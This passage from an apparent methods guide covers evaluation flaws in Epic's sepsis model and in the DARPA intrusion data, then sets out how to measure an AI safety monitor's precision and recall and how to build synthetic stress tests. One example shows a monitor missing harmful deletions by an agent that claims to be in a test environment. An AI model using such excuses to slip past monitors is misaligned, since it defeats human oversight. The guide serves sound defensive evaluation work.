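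Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, which a hospital assigns when it charges for treatment. Wong and colleagues at Michigan counted patients who met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or who had a diagnosis code for sepsis backed by clinical criteria. A hospital can bill for sepsis without recording the hour it began, and a case that no clinician recognised may never get a sepsis code. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but called its definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

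Some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may also be due to distribution shift, because the hospitals differed. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once.

### Warnings that came after the doctor's suspicion

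Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 p.m. and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At 2.20 p.m. the model receives the orders and its score rises above 6. At 3 p.m. the patient's results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation that counts every score before 3 p.m. credits the model with warning 40 minutes early, although the doctor had already ordered treatment.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They used 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, of which 4.9% involved sepsis, and looked for four signs that clinicians had begun to act: orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps to show how ill a patient is). In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these came before the patient met the criteria. The team then scored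 version 1 three times, with the same patients and the same definition of sepsis:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the bottom row, precision is about the same as the base rate, so an alert gave staff almost no information. The middle row uses the same cut-off as earlier evaluations, and its AUROC is almost the same as the one Wong and colleagues found.

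Epic's documented range of 0.76 to 0.83 lies between the top two rows. A different rule about which scores to count could therefore produce the whole gap between Epic and its critics, even if the hospital and the definition stayed the same, but this does not establish that Epic counted late scores.

Kamran and colleagues call the problem label leakage. It resembles incorporation bias, but the model and the label share the clinician's opinion rather than the model's output. The opinion reaches the inputs through the medications and procedures recorded there, and it can also reach the label. A billing code depends on a diagnosis, and researchers who apply formal definitions to old records often require orders for a blood culture and antibiotics as evidence that someone suspected an infection. A case that every clinician missed may therefore be absent from the labels, and then missing it doesn't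 lower the model's measured performance. Counting only scores from before the first order removes the clinician's suspicion from the inputs but leaves it in the label.

The AUROC depended on the type of order used as the cut-off. It was 0.53 when the team counted only scores from before the blood culture order, and 0.61 when they counted only those from before the order for fluids, just below the 0.62 in the middle row. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the health data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). The two cut-offs are not quite comparable, because only 29% of the sepsis cases had an order for fluids, against 72% for a blood culture, so the fluids cut-off removed far fewer scores.

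The fall to 0.47 probably overstates the leak. An earlier cut-off leaves the model with less data about each patient, which would make even a model that ignored the doctors' orders less accurate. The team also gave each stay the highest score the model had produced before the cut-off. Half the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, enough time for about 15 scores, while the typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours, enough for about 258. The highest of 258 scores will tend to exceed the highest of 15 even if the scores are random, which could help to explain an AUROC below 0.5. In the top row, patients with sepsis have more scores because they stayed for a median of 268 hours, which would tend to raise the AUROC.

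Even a warning before the formal onset of sepsis may come too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset set by Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner in a survey about sick patients than on a busy ward, so the gap could be smaller in practice. But a model trained to predict the Sepsis-3 onset is predicting a moment by which many clinicians would already have started treatment.

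### Epic's replies and version 2

Epic disputed the 2021 study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company also said that customers could find accuracy measurements and details of the model's training on its website. After the 2024 study, a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with other workflows and published on its benefits for patients.

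Both sides could be right. An alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion may still get antibiotics to the patient sooner, for instance if the doctor has ordered a test and moved on to another patient. An AUROC cannot measure that benefit, so a hospital would have to compare what happens to patients with and without the alerts.

Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It replaces the fixed formula with a large set of decision trees, trained on data from local patients with Sepsis-3 as the label. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the inputs still include medication and procedures, so leakage is still possible.

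Version 2's results are nevertheless much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The AUROCs were only slightly lower for scores given before clinicians had recognised the sepsis, the test that version 1 failed. The study of different definitions found an AUROC of 0.75 for scores given before the first lactate order. Version 2 therefore seems to add information that clinicians have not yet acted on, though at the four health systems its precision was still low and it raised many alerts.

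Version 2's measured performance also depends heavily on the scoring rule. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 when each patient counts once and 0.62 when each prediction counts separately. Precision was 14.5% by the first method and 4% by the second. The lower figures may be closer to what a nurse experiences when responding to alerts as they arrive.

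### DARPA's simulated air base

Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the DARPA tests. Real network traffic contains private email and passwords, so the laboratory could not simply publish a recording of it. Instead, it wrote programs that imitated the users of a fictional Air Force base, recorded the traffic they produced, and launched attacks on a few machines in the same test network. The labels were unusually good because the testers knew the time and target of each attack.

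The 1999 procedure also guarded against tuning systems on the test data. Eight organisations entered 18 systems and received three weeks of traffic for development. Three months later they received two weeks of test traffic with 201 attacks, many of new types. At a limit of ten false alarms a day, the best four systems detected between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to find.

McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) focused on the 1998 test and objected mainly to its harmless traffic. False alarms come from harmless traffic, but he found no published evidence that a detector would raise them as often on simulated traffic as on real traffic. Real networks are full of what engineers call "crud", such as malformed packets from badly written software (a packet is the small unit in which networks send data). Much of it looks suspicious without being an attack, and as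 far as he could tell, the simulation left it out.

The simulated base also had little traffic. McHugh estimated its average at a few tens of kilobits per second, while one university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. A detector's false alarms per day rise with the volume of traffic, and he thought a realistic volume might multiply them by ten to a hundred. The mix of attacks was also unrealistic. In practice, probes, in which an attacker looks for weak points, were by far the most common attacks, but they made up only 64 of the some 300 in the simulation, while 114 were attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a machine.

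He did not claim that any of this had changed the outcome. In a section on whether it mattered, he wrote "Perhaps and perhaps not" and put the burden of proof on the testers. He also said that the project was the only large-scale attempt at an objective test that he knew of, and that it was useful for rough comparisons.

### A detector that reads one byte

*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) showed that it did matter for anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag whatever departs from it. Mahoney and Chan wrote a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It examined a single byte, a number from 0 to 255, in the first packet of each incoming connection. It memorised the values that occurred in attack-free training traffic, then raised an alarm at any other value.

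When the detector read the third byte of the sender's address, it found 79 of the 177 attacks that had left evidence in the traffic Mahoney and Chan used, or 45%, with 43 false alarms. That would have put it among the top systems of 1999. Mahoney and Chan had chosen the candidate bytes using earlier weeks of data rather than by searching the test set, though 79 was the best of several results.

It worked because the simulated base had so few visitors that an unfamiliar address usually belonged to an attacker. Only 29 outside addresses opened connections to it in two weeks of attack-free traffic. A public web server, by contrast, constantly receives connections from new addresses. On a real university server, Mahoney and Chan counted 24,924 addresses over ten weeks, and more than half of them appeared only in the second half of the recording.

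The equipment left other traces, comparable to telltale words in generated text. Every packet carries a counter that each router on its path lowers by one. In many attacks this counter was one lower than in the harmless traffic, probably because the laboratory had generated the two on different physical machines. The packets in a simulated flooding attack called smurf contained checksum errors, which a real smurf attack should not produce. The only simulated email connections that skipped the customary greeting were two attacks, while 3% of real email connections skipped it.

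### What happened when real traffic went in

Mahoney and Chan then added real traffic from the university server to the training and test data, one hour for each simulated hour. They shifted the timestamps so that the server appeared to belong to the simulated base. The detector that read the third address byte found no attacks in the mixed traffic. When it read the packet counter instead, it found 24 attacks with 4 false alarms in the simulated traffic alone, and 5 attacks with 43 false alarms in the mixed traffic.

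They repeated the experiment with five serious detectors, four of which they had built. They also judged whether each detection had a plausible cause. For example, an unfamiliar address is a plausible clue to an attack on a password-protected service with regular users, but not to an attack on a public website. The table gives the attacks detected at 100 false alarms, or 200 for SPADE.

| Detector | Simulated traffic | Of these, plausible | Mixed traffic | Of these, plausible |
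|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |

Across the five detectors, implausible detections fell from 160 to 25, which is good evidence that the real traffic had removed most of the artefacts. Plausible detections also fell, from 159 to 82. Realistic traffic makes the task harder even for a detector that uses the right features, because it causes more false alarms and so requires a higher threshold.

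Some of that second drop may be an artefact of the repair. The real traffic contained attacks, and Mahoney and Chan found 33 suspicious web requests in it by hand. A detector that trains on unlabelled attacks may learn to accept similar ones. Mahoney and Chan also acknowledge that the judgements of plausibility were partly subjective. All the real traffic came from one department's server, and it could not expose every artefact. For example, it contained no telnet traffic (an old way of logging in to a remote machine), so any artefacts in the simulated telnet sessions would have remained.

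Mahoney and Chan still wanted to keep the simulated attacks, because most of them ran published attack code against real machines, and assembling and labelling a new collection would have been expensive. They proposed combining these attacks with harmless background traffic from a real network. Privacy would usually prevent researchers from sharing the real traffic, but others could still reproduce part of each result. The artefacts also matter less for detectors that search for known attack patterns, because these detectors do not depend on a model of normal traffic. The artefacts may not have affected records from inside the attacked machines either, since real hardware and software produced those records.

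Many researchers kept using the data without repairing it. According to a letter in the data-mining newsletter KDnuggets (2007), they used the DARPA traffic, and a popular machine-learning dataset derived from it, because they had nothing better.

### Different faults, different repairs

The evaluations of Epic's sepsis alarm used real patients in real hospitals, but both the inputs and the label contained the clinicians' judgement. Adding more real patients would not have fixed this. The remedy was to count only the scores from before clinicians acted. The DARPA tests had accurate labels that did not depend on the detectors, so relabelling the attacks would not have helped. Their examples, including the packet counters, carried traces of how the laboratory had made them, and the remedy was to use real background traffic.

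Tests of AI monitors can have either fault. If a transcript includes a user's complaint or another filter's refusal that the labeller also relied on, the monitor can score well by repeating the user's or filter's judgement. A monitor can also score well by identifying a transcript's source when each source has only one label, as in the datasets that Fomin pooled. Mahoney and Chan avoided this second fault by keeping the simulated harmless traffic alongside the real traffic, so that a detector could not score well by flagging everything simulated as an attack.

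## Combining real transcripts, hand labels and synthetic stress tests

Mahoney and Chan's remedy for the DARPA data was to combine real background traffic with constructed attacks. A small team can test an AI monitor similarly, by measuring precision and recall on hand-labelled real transcripts and using synthetic transcripts to check particular ways the monitor might fail. This takes about four people: the monitor's author, two labellers and someone to settle disputes. In the main example below, the team's monitor has flagged 500 of 100,000 real transcripts.

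### From a written definition to a single score

The team starts by writing down what counts as harmful. The definition needs to be more specific than "dangerous agent behaviour". It might cover any transcript in which the agent deleted, changed or sent something without the user's permission, whatever the agent thought it was doing. It should also include a dozen borderline cases with verdicts, such as an agent that deletes its own temporary files. Two people then try out the definition on about 50 transcripts that will not be in the test. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a paper on mixing language models with human labellers, recommends using disagreements to find ambiguities and improve the guidelines. The team makes any changes before anyone sees the monitor's results, because changing the definition afterwards would be a way of tuning the score.

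The author then freezes the monitor, recording the prompt or weights, the threshold and the exact version of any language model it uses. The test transcripts should date from after the freeze, so nobody could have tuned the monitor on them.

The team samples at random from all the traffic it wants to make a claim about, including the long, dull and confusing transcripts. Here it takes all 500 flagged transcripts and a random 2,000 of the 99,500 unflagged ones. It then removes the monitor's verdicts and scores and shuffles the 2,500 together, because a labeller who knew that a batch was unflagged would expect to find nothing in it.

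Two people other than the author label every transcript without consulting each other. They must choose "harmful" or "harmless", but they can mark a verdict as doubtful. Doubtful transcripts stay in the test. A third person, who also cannot see the monitor's output, settles disagreements by applying the written definition. The team keeps both the original labels and the final ones.

Nobody compares the labels with the monitor's verdicts before this point, and the comparison happens only once. If a disappointing result leads the author to improve the monitor, the 2,500 transcripts become development data, and the next test needs a fresh sample.

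### Cohen's kappa on common and rare harm

Suppose that the two labellers gave these verdicts:

| | Flagged transcripts | Unflagged transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose harmful | 180 | 1 |
| Only labeller A chose harmful | 30 | 2 |
| Only labeller B chose harmful | 20 | 1 |
| Both chose harmless | 270 | 1,996 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 99.85% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 51.6% | 99.75% |
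| Cohen's kappa | 0.79 | 0.40 |

Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the labellers achieved:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the raw agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Among the flagged transcripts, A chose "harmful" for 42% and B for 40%. If they had chosen at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.42 × 0.40 + 0.58 × 0.60 = 51.6% of transcripts. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.516)/(1 − 0.516), or 0.79.

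The two labellers disagreed about only 3 of the 2,000 unflagged transcripts, yet kappa is 0.40, because chance agreement is high when harm is rare. *Using a new interrater reliability method* (Aghajani and Asgarian, 2019) lists this dependence on prevalence as one of kappa's two main weaknesses. If both labellers had called all 2,000 transcripts harmless, kappa would be zero divided by zero. This happened to two pairs of reviewers in *Clinical and healthcare systems-level interventions for postpartum hemorrhage prevention and management*, a review of medical studies, because both members of each pair rejected every article in their batch. A team should therefore publish the four counts along with kappa, separately for flagged and unflagged transcripts.

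The third person decides that 20 of the 50 disputed flagged transcripts and 1 of the 3 disputed unflagged ones are harmful. The final counts are 200 harmful transcripts among the 500 flagged and 2 among the 2,000 unflagged.

### When the author is the only labeller

An author who works alone can still label blind. A short script can shuffle the transcripts, remove the scores and save the key in a file that the author does not open until labelling is finished. Waiting a few weeks after building the monitor also helps, because the author will remember less about what it flagged.

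The author can later relabel 200 randomly chosen transcripts without looking at the earlier verdicts. This measures stability, which is whether a labeller repeats their own verdicts. Stability is one of three kinds of reliability that *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) takes from the methodologist Krippendorff. Relabelling does not measure the other two, reproducibility (whether different labellers agree) and accuracy (whether the labels match a given standard).

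One person's labels can be very consistent over time. For *Correction as Annotation* (2026), the paper's author, an expert, marked the grammar of medieval Latin documents in which the same phrases recurred weeks or months apart. The author's decisions about repeated phrases matched at least 99.3% of the time. The author warned that a second person might have decided differently, and that repeated phrases are the easiest to label consistently.

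Annotators can rate consistently over time and still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of model responses on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, no rating moved by more than one point. But agreement between annotators on similarity of meaning was only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa on which 1 is perfect. The study also included pairs of identical responses to catch inattentive annotators, and a transcript labeller can include a few unmistakable cases for the same purpose.

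An author who works alone should therefore try to find a second reader, even for a day, who could label about 100 transcripts. These should include every unflagged transcript the author judged harmful, the doubtful cases and a random sample of the rest. If nobody is available, the author should disclose this and treat the recall figure as probably too high.

### Estimating recall from unflagged transcripts

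With 200 harmful transcripts among the 500 flagged, precision is 40%. The team read all 500, so this figure has no sampling error. For the misses, each of the 2,000 sampled transcripts represents 99,500/2,000, or 49.75, unflagged ones. The 2 harmful ones therefore imply about 100 misses:

recall ≈ 200 / (200 + 2 × 49.75) ≈ 67%.

The team has a good measurement of precision, but 2 is a very small number to base an estimate of recall on. An exact 95% interval for the number of misses runs from about 12 to 359, so recall could be anywhere between 36% and 94%.

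The three disputed transcripts have a large effect on estimated recall, which would be 80% if the third person had judged none of them harmful and 50% if that person had judged all three harmful.

Careless labelling would do as much damage. A labeller who marks one harmless transcript in 1,000 as harmful will produce about two false positives in this sample, as many as there are truly harmful transcripts. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, point out the same danger in measuring how common rule-breaking posts are on Pinterest. Someone should therefore reread every transcript labelled harmful in the unflagged sample. The reader should also get some transcripts labelled harmless, without knowing which are which, because rereading only the harmful ones can only reduce the number of misses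 and so raise recall.

Lawyers have a similar problem when they search millions of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a small sample of the unretrieved documents may contain nothing relevant, which makes recall look perfect when it isn't. People who evaluate their own searches therefore have an incentive to sample too little. Small samples can also inflate the average estimate. In one of Webber's examples, true recall is 25%, but samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents give an average estimate of 31%.

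The usual formula for the interval, which assumes a bell curve, also works badly when relevant documents are rare. In simulations modelled on legal searches, Webber found that its 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time on average, compared with 95% for his preferred method. That method starts from a weak assumption about how common relevant documents are, updates it with the counts from each sample, and simulates the recall values that remain plausible.

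A sample's "margin of error" can be just as misleading. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors of legal search tools for advertising a margin of ±5% when they mean only that they drew a random sample of 385 documents. By that convention, the sample of 2,000 unflagged transcripts has a margin of about ±2%, even though recall could be 36% or 94%. Reporting that 2 of the 2,000 sampled transcripts were harmful is clearer.

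If the sample had contained no harmful transcripts, estimated recall would have been 100%. But when an event never occurs in n random trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is about 3/n. For 2,000 transcripts this is 0.15%, or about 149 misses, so the team could claim only that recall was at least 57%. To show that recall was at least 90%, the labellers would have to read about 13,000 unflagged transcripts and find none harmful.

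### Sampling more heavily among high scores

Most of the labelling so far went on transcripts that were almost certain to be harmless. The problem is worse for a team that samples all its traffic at random, without separating flagged from unflagged. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that the number of labels needed to estimate recall this way is proportional to

R(1 − R) / (w²ε),

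where R is recall, w is the precision the team wants and ε is the base rate. If harm becomes ten times rarer, the team needs ten times as many labels. With a recall of 67% and a base rate of 0.3%, as in the example, it would need about 28,000 labels for an interval of 10 percentage points either way.

Many monitors produce a score, and unflagged transcripts that scored just below the threshold are more likely to be harmful than the rest. The team can sample more of these and correct for it with weights. Suppose it spends its 2,000 labels on 500 of the 2,500 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts and 1,500 of the other 97,000. A transcript from the first group then represents 5 transcripts, and one from the second about 65. If the labellers find 16 harmful transcripts in the first group and none in the second, the monitor missed about 80. The table uses Webber's method for both designs, which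 gives a somewhat narrower interval for the simple sample than the exact one above:

| Sample of 2,000 | Harmful transcripts found | Estimated misses | 95% interval for misses | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 2 | 100 | 21 to 317 | 39% to 90% |
| Weighted towards high scores | 16 and 0 | 80 | 59 to 246 | 45% to 77% |

The recall interval is about a third narrower for the same amount of work. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group, where one harmful transcript would have raised the estimated number of misses from 80 to 145.

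With a computer, the team can give each transcript its own chance of selection instead of using two groups. Dobi and colleagues select posts in proportion to

views × (s^γ + ε),

where s is a risk score, γ controls how strongly the sample favours high scores, and ε is now a small constant that gives every post some chance of selection. They then divide by each post's chance of selection, so the score affects which posts they check but not how they label them. In their simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%. Raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because the few low-scoring violations in the sample then carried enormous weights.

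Score-based sampling is riskiest when the score is confidently wrong. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 142,404 card payments, of which 223 were fraudulent. When only 2.5% of the payments were labelled, the smallest budget tested, the 95% intervals from three score-guided methods contained the true fraud rate only 63% to 82% of the time, compared with 92% for uniform sampling. The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a fraud probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples that missed these payments gave estimates that were too low and intervals that were too narrow.

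Kinds of harm that a monitor's author never thought of are likely to get low scores from the monitor, so in the example three-quarters of the labels went to the low-scoring group. Scores from an unrelated monitor would be an even better guide to where to look for them.

### Prediction-powered inference

A team can also have a language model label every transcript and use a smaller set of hand labels to correct it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced the general method. To estimate how common harm is, the team takes the rate according to the model and adds the average difference between human and model labels on a random sample:

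estimated rate = model's rate on all transcripts + (human rate − model's rate on the hand-labelled sample).

Suppose that on another service, where harm is more common, a model labels 4.0% of 100,000 transcripts harmful. People label a random 1,000 of them and find 3.2% harmful, while the model labels 4.4% of the same 1,000 harmful. The model is evidently too strict by 1.2 percentage points, so the estimate is

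4.0% + (3.2% − 4.4%) = 2.8%.

If the monitor correctly flags 2.0% of all transcripts, its recall is about 2.0/2.8, or 71%.

Combining the model's labels with hand labels gives a narrower interval than hand labels alone. Suppose that in the hand-labelled sample, people and the model both found harm in 28 transcripts, the model alone in 16 and people alone in 4. The 95% interval is then 2.8% plus or minus 0.9 percentage points, compared with 3.2% plus or minus 1.1 from hand labels. Without the model, the team would have needed about 1,500 hand labels for an equally narrow interval.

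A bad labelling model can make the interval wider than it would be with hand labels alone. Here people and the model disagreed on 20 transcripts, and the interval would have been wider if they had disagreed on more than about 31. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the model's labels by a number λ. Setting λ to 0 uses only the hand labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. With a good choice of λ, the estimate is at least as precise as one from hand labels alone. In this example, the best value is about 0.63, which gives 2.9% plus or minus 0.7 points.

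Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, list three assumptions:

- The hand-labelled transcripts come from the same population as the rest, which a random sample ensures.
- The model learned from other data, not from the hand labels that correct it.
- The model has all the information it needs for every transcript, whether or not people labelled it.

An author can easily break the second assumption by accident, for example by rewording the labelling model's prompt until its labels match the hand labels, then using the same hand labels for the correction. The model's errors will look smaller than they are, and the interval will be too narrow. In a simulation in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) with 200 labelled cases, 95% intervals contained the true value only 87.1% of the time when the same cases were used to fit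 and correct the model. Cross-fitting, which splits the labelled cases into parts and computes the correction on each part using a model fitted to the others, raised this to 94.0%.

The method also assumes that the human labels are right. On average, it corrects for bias in the labelling model, even when that model misses the same kinds of cases as the monitor. But it can't detect the error if the human labellers miss those cases too.

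Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer an older correction that uses the labelling model's own error rates:

true rate = (model's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the labelling model's recall, and specificity is the share of harmless transcripts that it labels harmless. In the example they are 28/32, or 87.5%, and 952/968, or 98.3%, which gives a corrected rate of 2.7%. Lee and colleagues argue that this correction stays unbiased when the hand-labelled set differs from the test data, for example because half its transcripts are harmful. But the model's sensitivity and specificity must be the same in both sets. If the harmful half consists of obvious cases, the measured sensitivity will be too high and the correction will be wrong. Dobi and colleagues therefore measure both rates on a random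 subset of the sample whose prevalence they are estimating.

Neither correction helps much when harm is very rare. In the main example, the 2,000 hand-labelled transcripts would still include only two harmful ones. If the labelling model missed one of them, that mistake would represent about 50 transcripts in the correction.

### Designing synthetic stress tests

Real transcripts can't show how a monitor would handle harm that hasn't happened yet, and they seldom show why it missed something. Synthetic stress tests can help with both if each one checks a single, specific hypothesis about how the monitor fails. For example, "the monitor overlooks deletions when the agent claims to be in a test environment" is specific enough, while "the monitor misses clever attacks" is too broad.

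To test this, a writer could produce 30 stories about an agent that deletes customer records, each in four versions. The table gives the number that an imaginary monitor flags:

| | Agent makes no claim | Agent claims to be in a test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: the records are live | 28 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Harmless twin: the records are a test copy | 3 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Recall is 93% without the claim and 37% with it. The versions are otherwise identical, so the claim must be the cause of the drop. The top left cell shows that the monitor can recognise this kind of deletion when the agent makes no excuse, and the harmless twins show that it does not flag every deletion. The computer's replies in each transcript have to show whether the records are live, since otherwise nobody could tell the twins apart.

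The same design works for false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues used it when they tested a question about the emergency exit with and without the word "emergency".

The monitor's author should suggest hypotheses, because they often have the best ideas about where the monitor is weak. But someone who has not seen the monitor's prompt, training data or output should write the transcripts and add their own hypotheses. An author who remembers that the prompt mentions "production databases" may use that phrase without noticing, which would make the test too easy. The same person should write both twins, with the same tools and at about the same length. Editing a real harmless transcript is better still, because any traces of the editing can then appear in both twins. Checking how closely synthetic transcripts resemble real ones can help, but it cannot show that the labels are right.

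Labellers should read the finished transcripts blind and in random order. If they do not see the difference the writer intended, the team should drop or rewrite all four versions before running the monitor, and record how many it dropped. The team should not remove any transcripts after the monitor has run.

These tests can be small because they are meant to find large effects. If the monitor had caught all 30 harmful transcripts with the excuse, its true miss rate on such transcripts could still be as high as 10%. That figure applies only to stories like the ones this writer produced, which may differ from what a real agent would do. Once the author has used a stress test to improve the monitor, someone needs to write new examples to check whether the improvement is real.

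The team should report each type of test separately and never pool the results with those from real data. In the main example, the monitor caught 200 of about 300 harmful real transcripts. If it also caught 95 of 100 synthetic ones, the pooled recall would be 295/400, or 74%. If the team had written 1,000 synthetic transcripts and the monitor had caught 950, pooled recall would be 88%. The increase would come entirely from adding more easy examples, since the monitor is the same in both cases.

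### Which data answer which question

| Question | Data that can answer it |
|---|---|
| What share of the monitor's flags are right? | Hand labels on flagged real transcripts |
| How much harm does it miss in current use? | Hand labels on a random or weighted sample of unflagged real transcripts |
| How common is harm? | Hand labels on real transcripts, with or without a labelling model |
| Does a particular feature cause it to fail? | Synthetic transcripts with matched twins |
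| Would it catch a kind of attack that nobody has seen in use? | Synthetic or staged attacks, for the kinds tested |
| Do its flags lead to action? | Attacks planted at the start of the whole pipeline |

A reader who has no access to the transcripts can still judge the result if the team discloses:

- the definition of harm, with its borderline cases
- who built the monitor, who wrote the synthetic examples, who labelled the data and who decided what to exclude, with the name of any language model that did any of these
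- the period and the kinds of traffic that the sample covers, and the number of transcripts excluded, with reasons
- the date of the freeze, the version and threshold, and how many times the team ran the test
- the numbers flagged, unflagged, sampled and found harmful, with any sampling weights
- whether labelling was blind, the four agreement counts, and how the team settled disputes
- intervals for precision and recall, and the method behind them
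- the results of every stress test, including those the monitor failed

Most of these items take one line each. The second matters most for spotting circularity because it shows whether the same person or model had more than one role.

### Privacy, cost and rarity

Many users would not want a stranger to read their transcripts, which can contain medical letters, passwords and company secrets. Pinterest's system labels content without user identities, restricts access to the samples and limits how long the company keeps them. Labelling without identities is harder with AI transcripts, because users often identify themselves in the text. A company can use labellers who already have permission to read such material, or recruit users who agree to share theirs. If it uses only volunteers' transcripts, it has to say so, because people with something to hide will not volunteer.

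The company can publish all the counts in the list above without publishing any transcripts. Outsiders would still have to trust the labels, so it would help if an independent reader labelled a random sample of the transcripts on the company's machines. Where law or contract forbids anyone to read the transcripts, the company can report a flag rate and the results of stress tests, but it cannot claim to have measured precision or recall in use.

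The time needed for hand labelling depends mostly on the length of the transcripts. Putting two labels on each of 2,500 transcripts, at three minutes per label, takes 250 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time. At 20 minutes per label, which might be realistic for long agent runs, it takes nearly 1,700 hours. Dobi and colleagues found that labelling with a language model cut costs by more than a factor of ten compared with human review, though they still have people check a random portion. A team with less money could label every transcript once, then add a second label to all the transcripts labelled harmful and a random selection of the others.

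A team that saves time by labelling fewer unflagged transcripts can't say much about recall. If it labels 300 and finds no harm, the number of misses in the example could still be almost 1,000, and recall could be as low as 17%. A team with only a few days for labelling would do better to label the flagged transcripts, report precision and make no claim about recall.

No random sample that a team could realistically label will be large enough to reliably include the rarest harms. If one transcript in a million is harmful, a team that reads 2,000 at random has about a 0.2% chance of finding one. Pooling several months of labels helps a little, as does sampling by score, though the latter carries the risks described above. The team can still use real traffic to measure how often the monitor raises false alarms, which synthetic data can't do reliably. It can measure recall only on synthetic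 and staged attacks, and it should report a separate figure for each kind of attack it tried.
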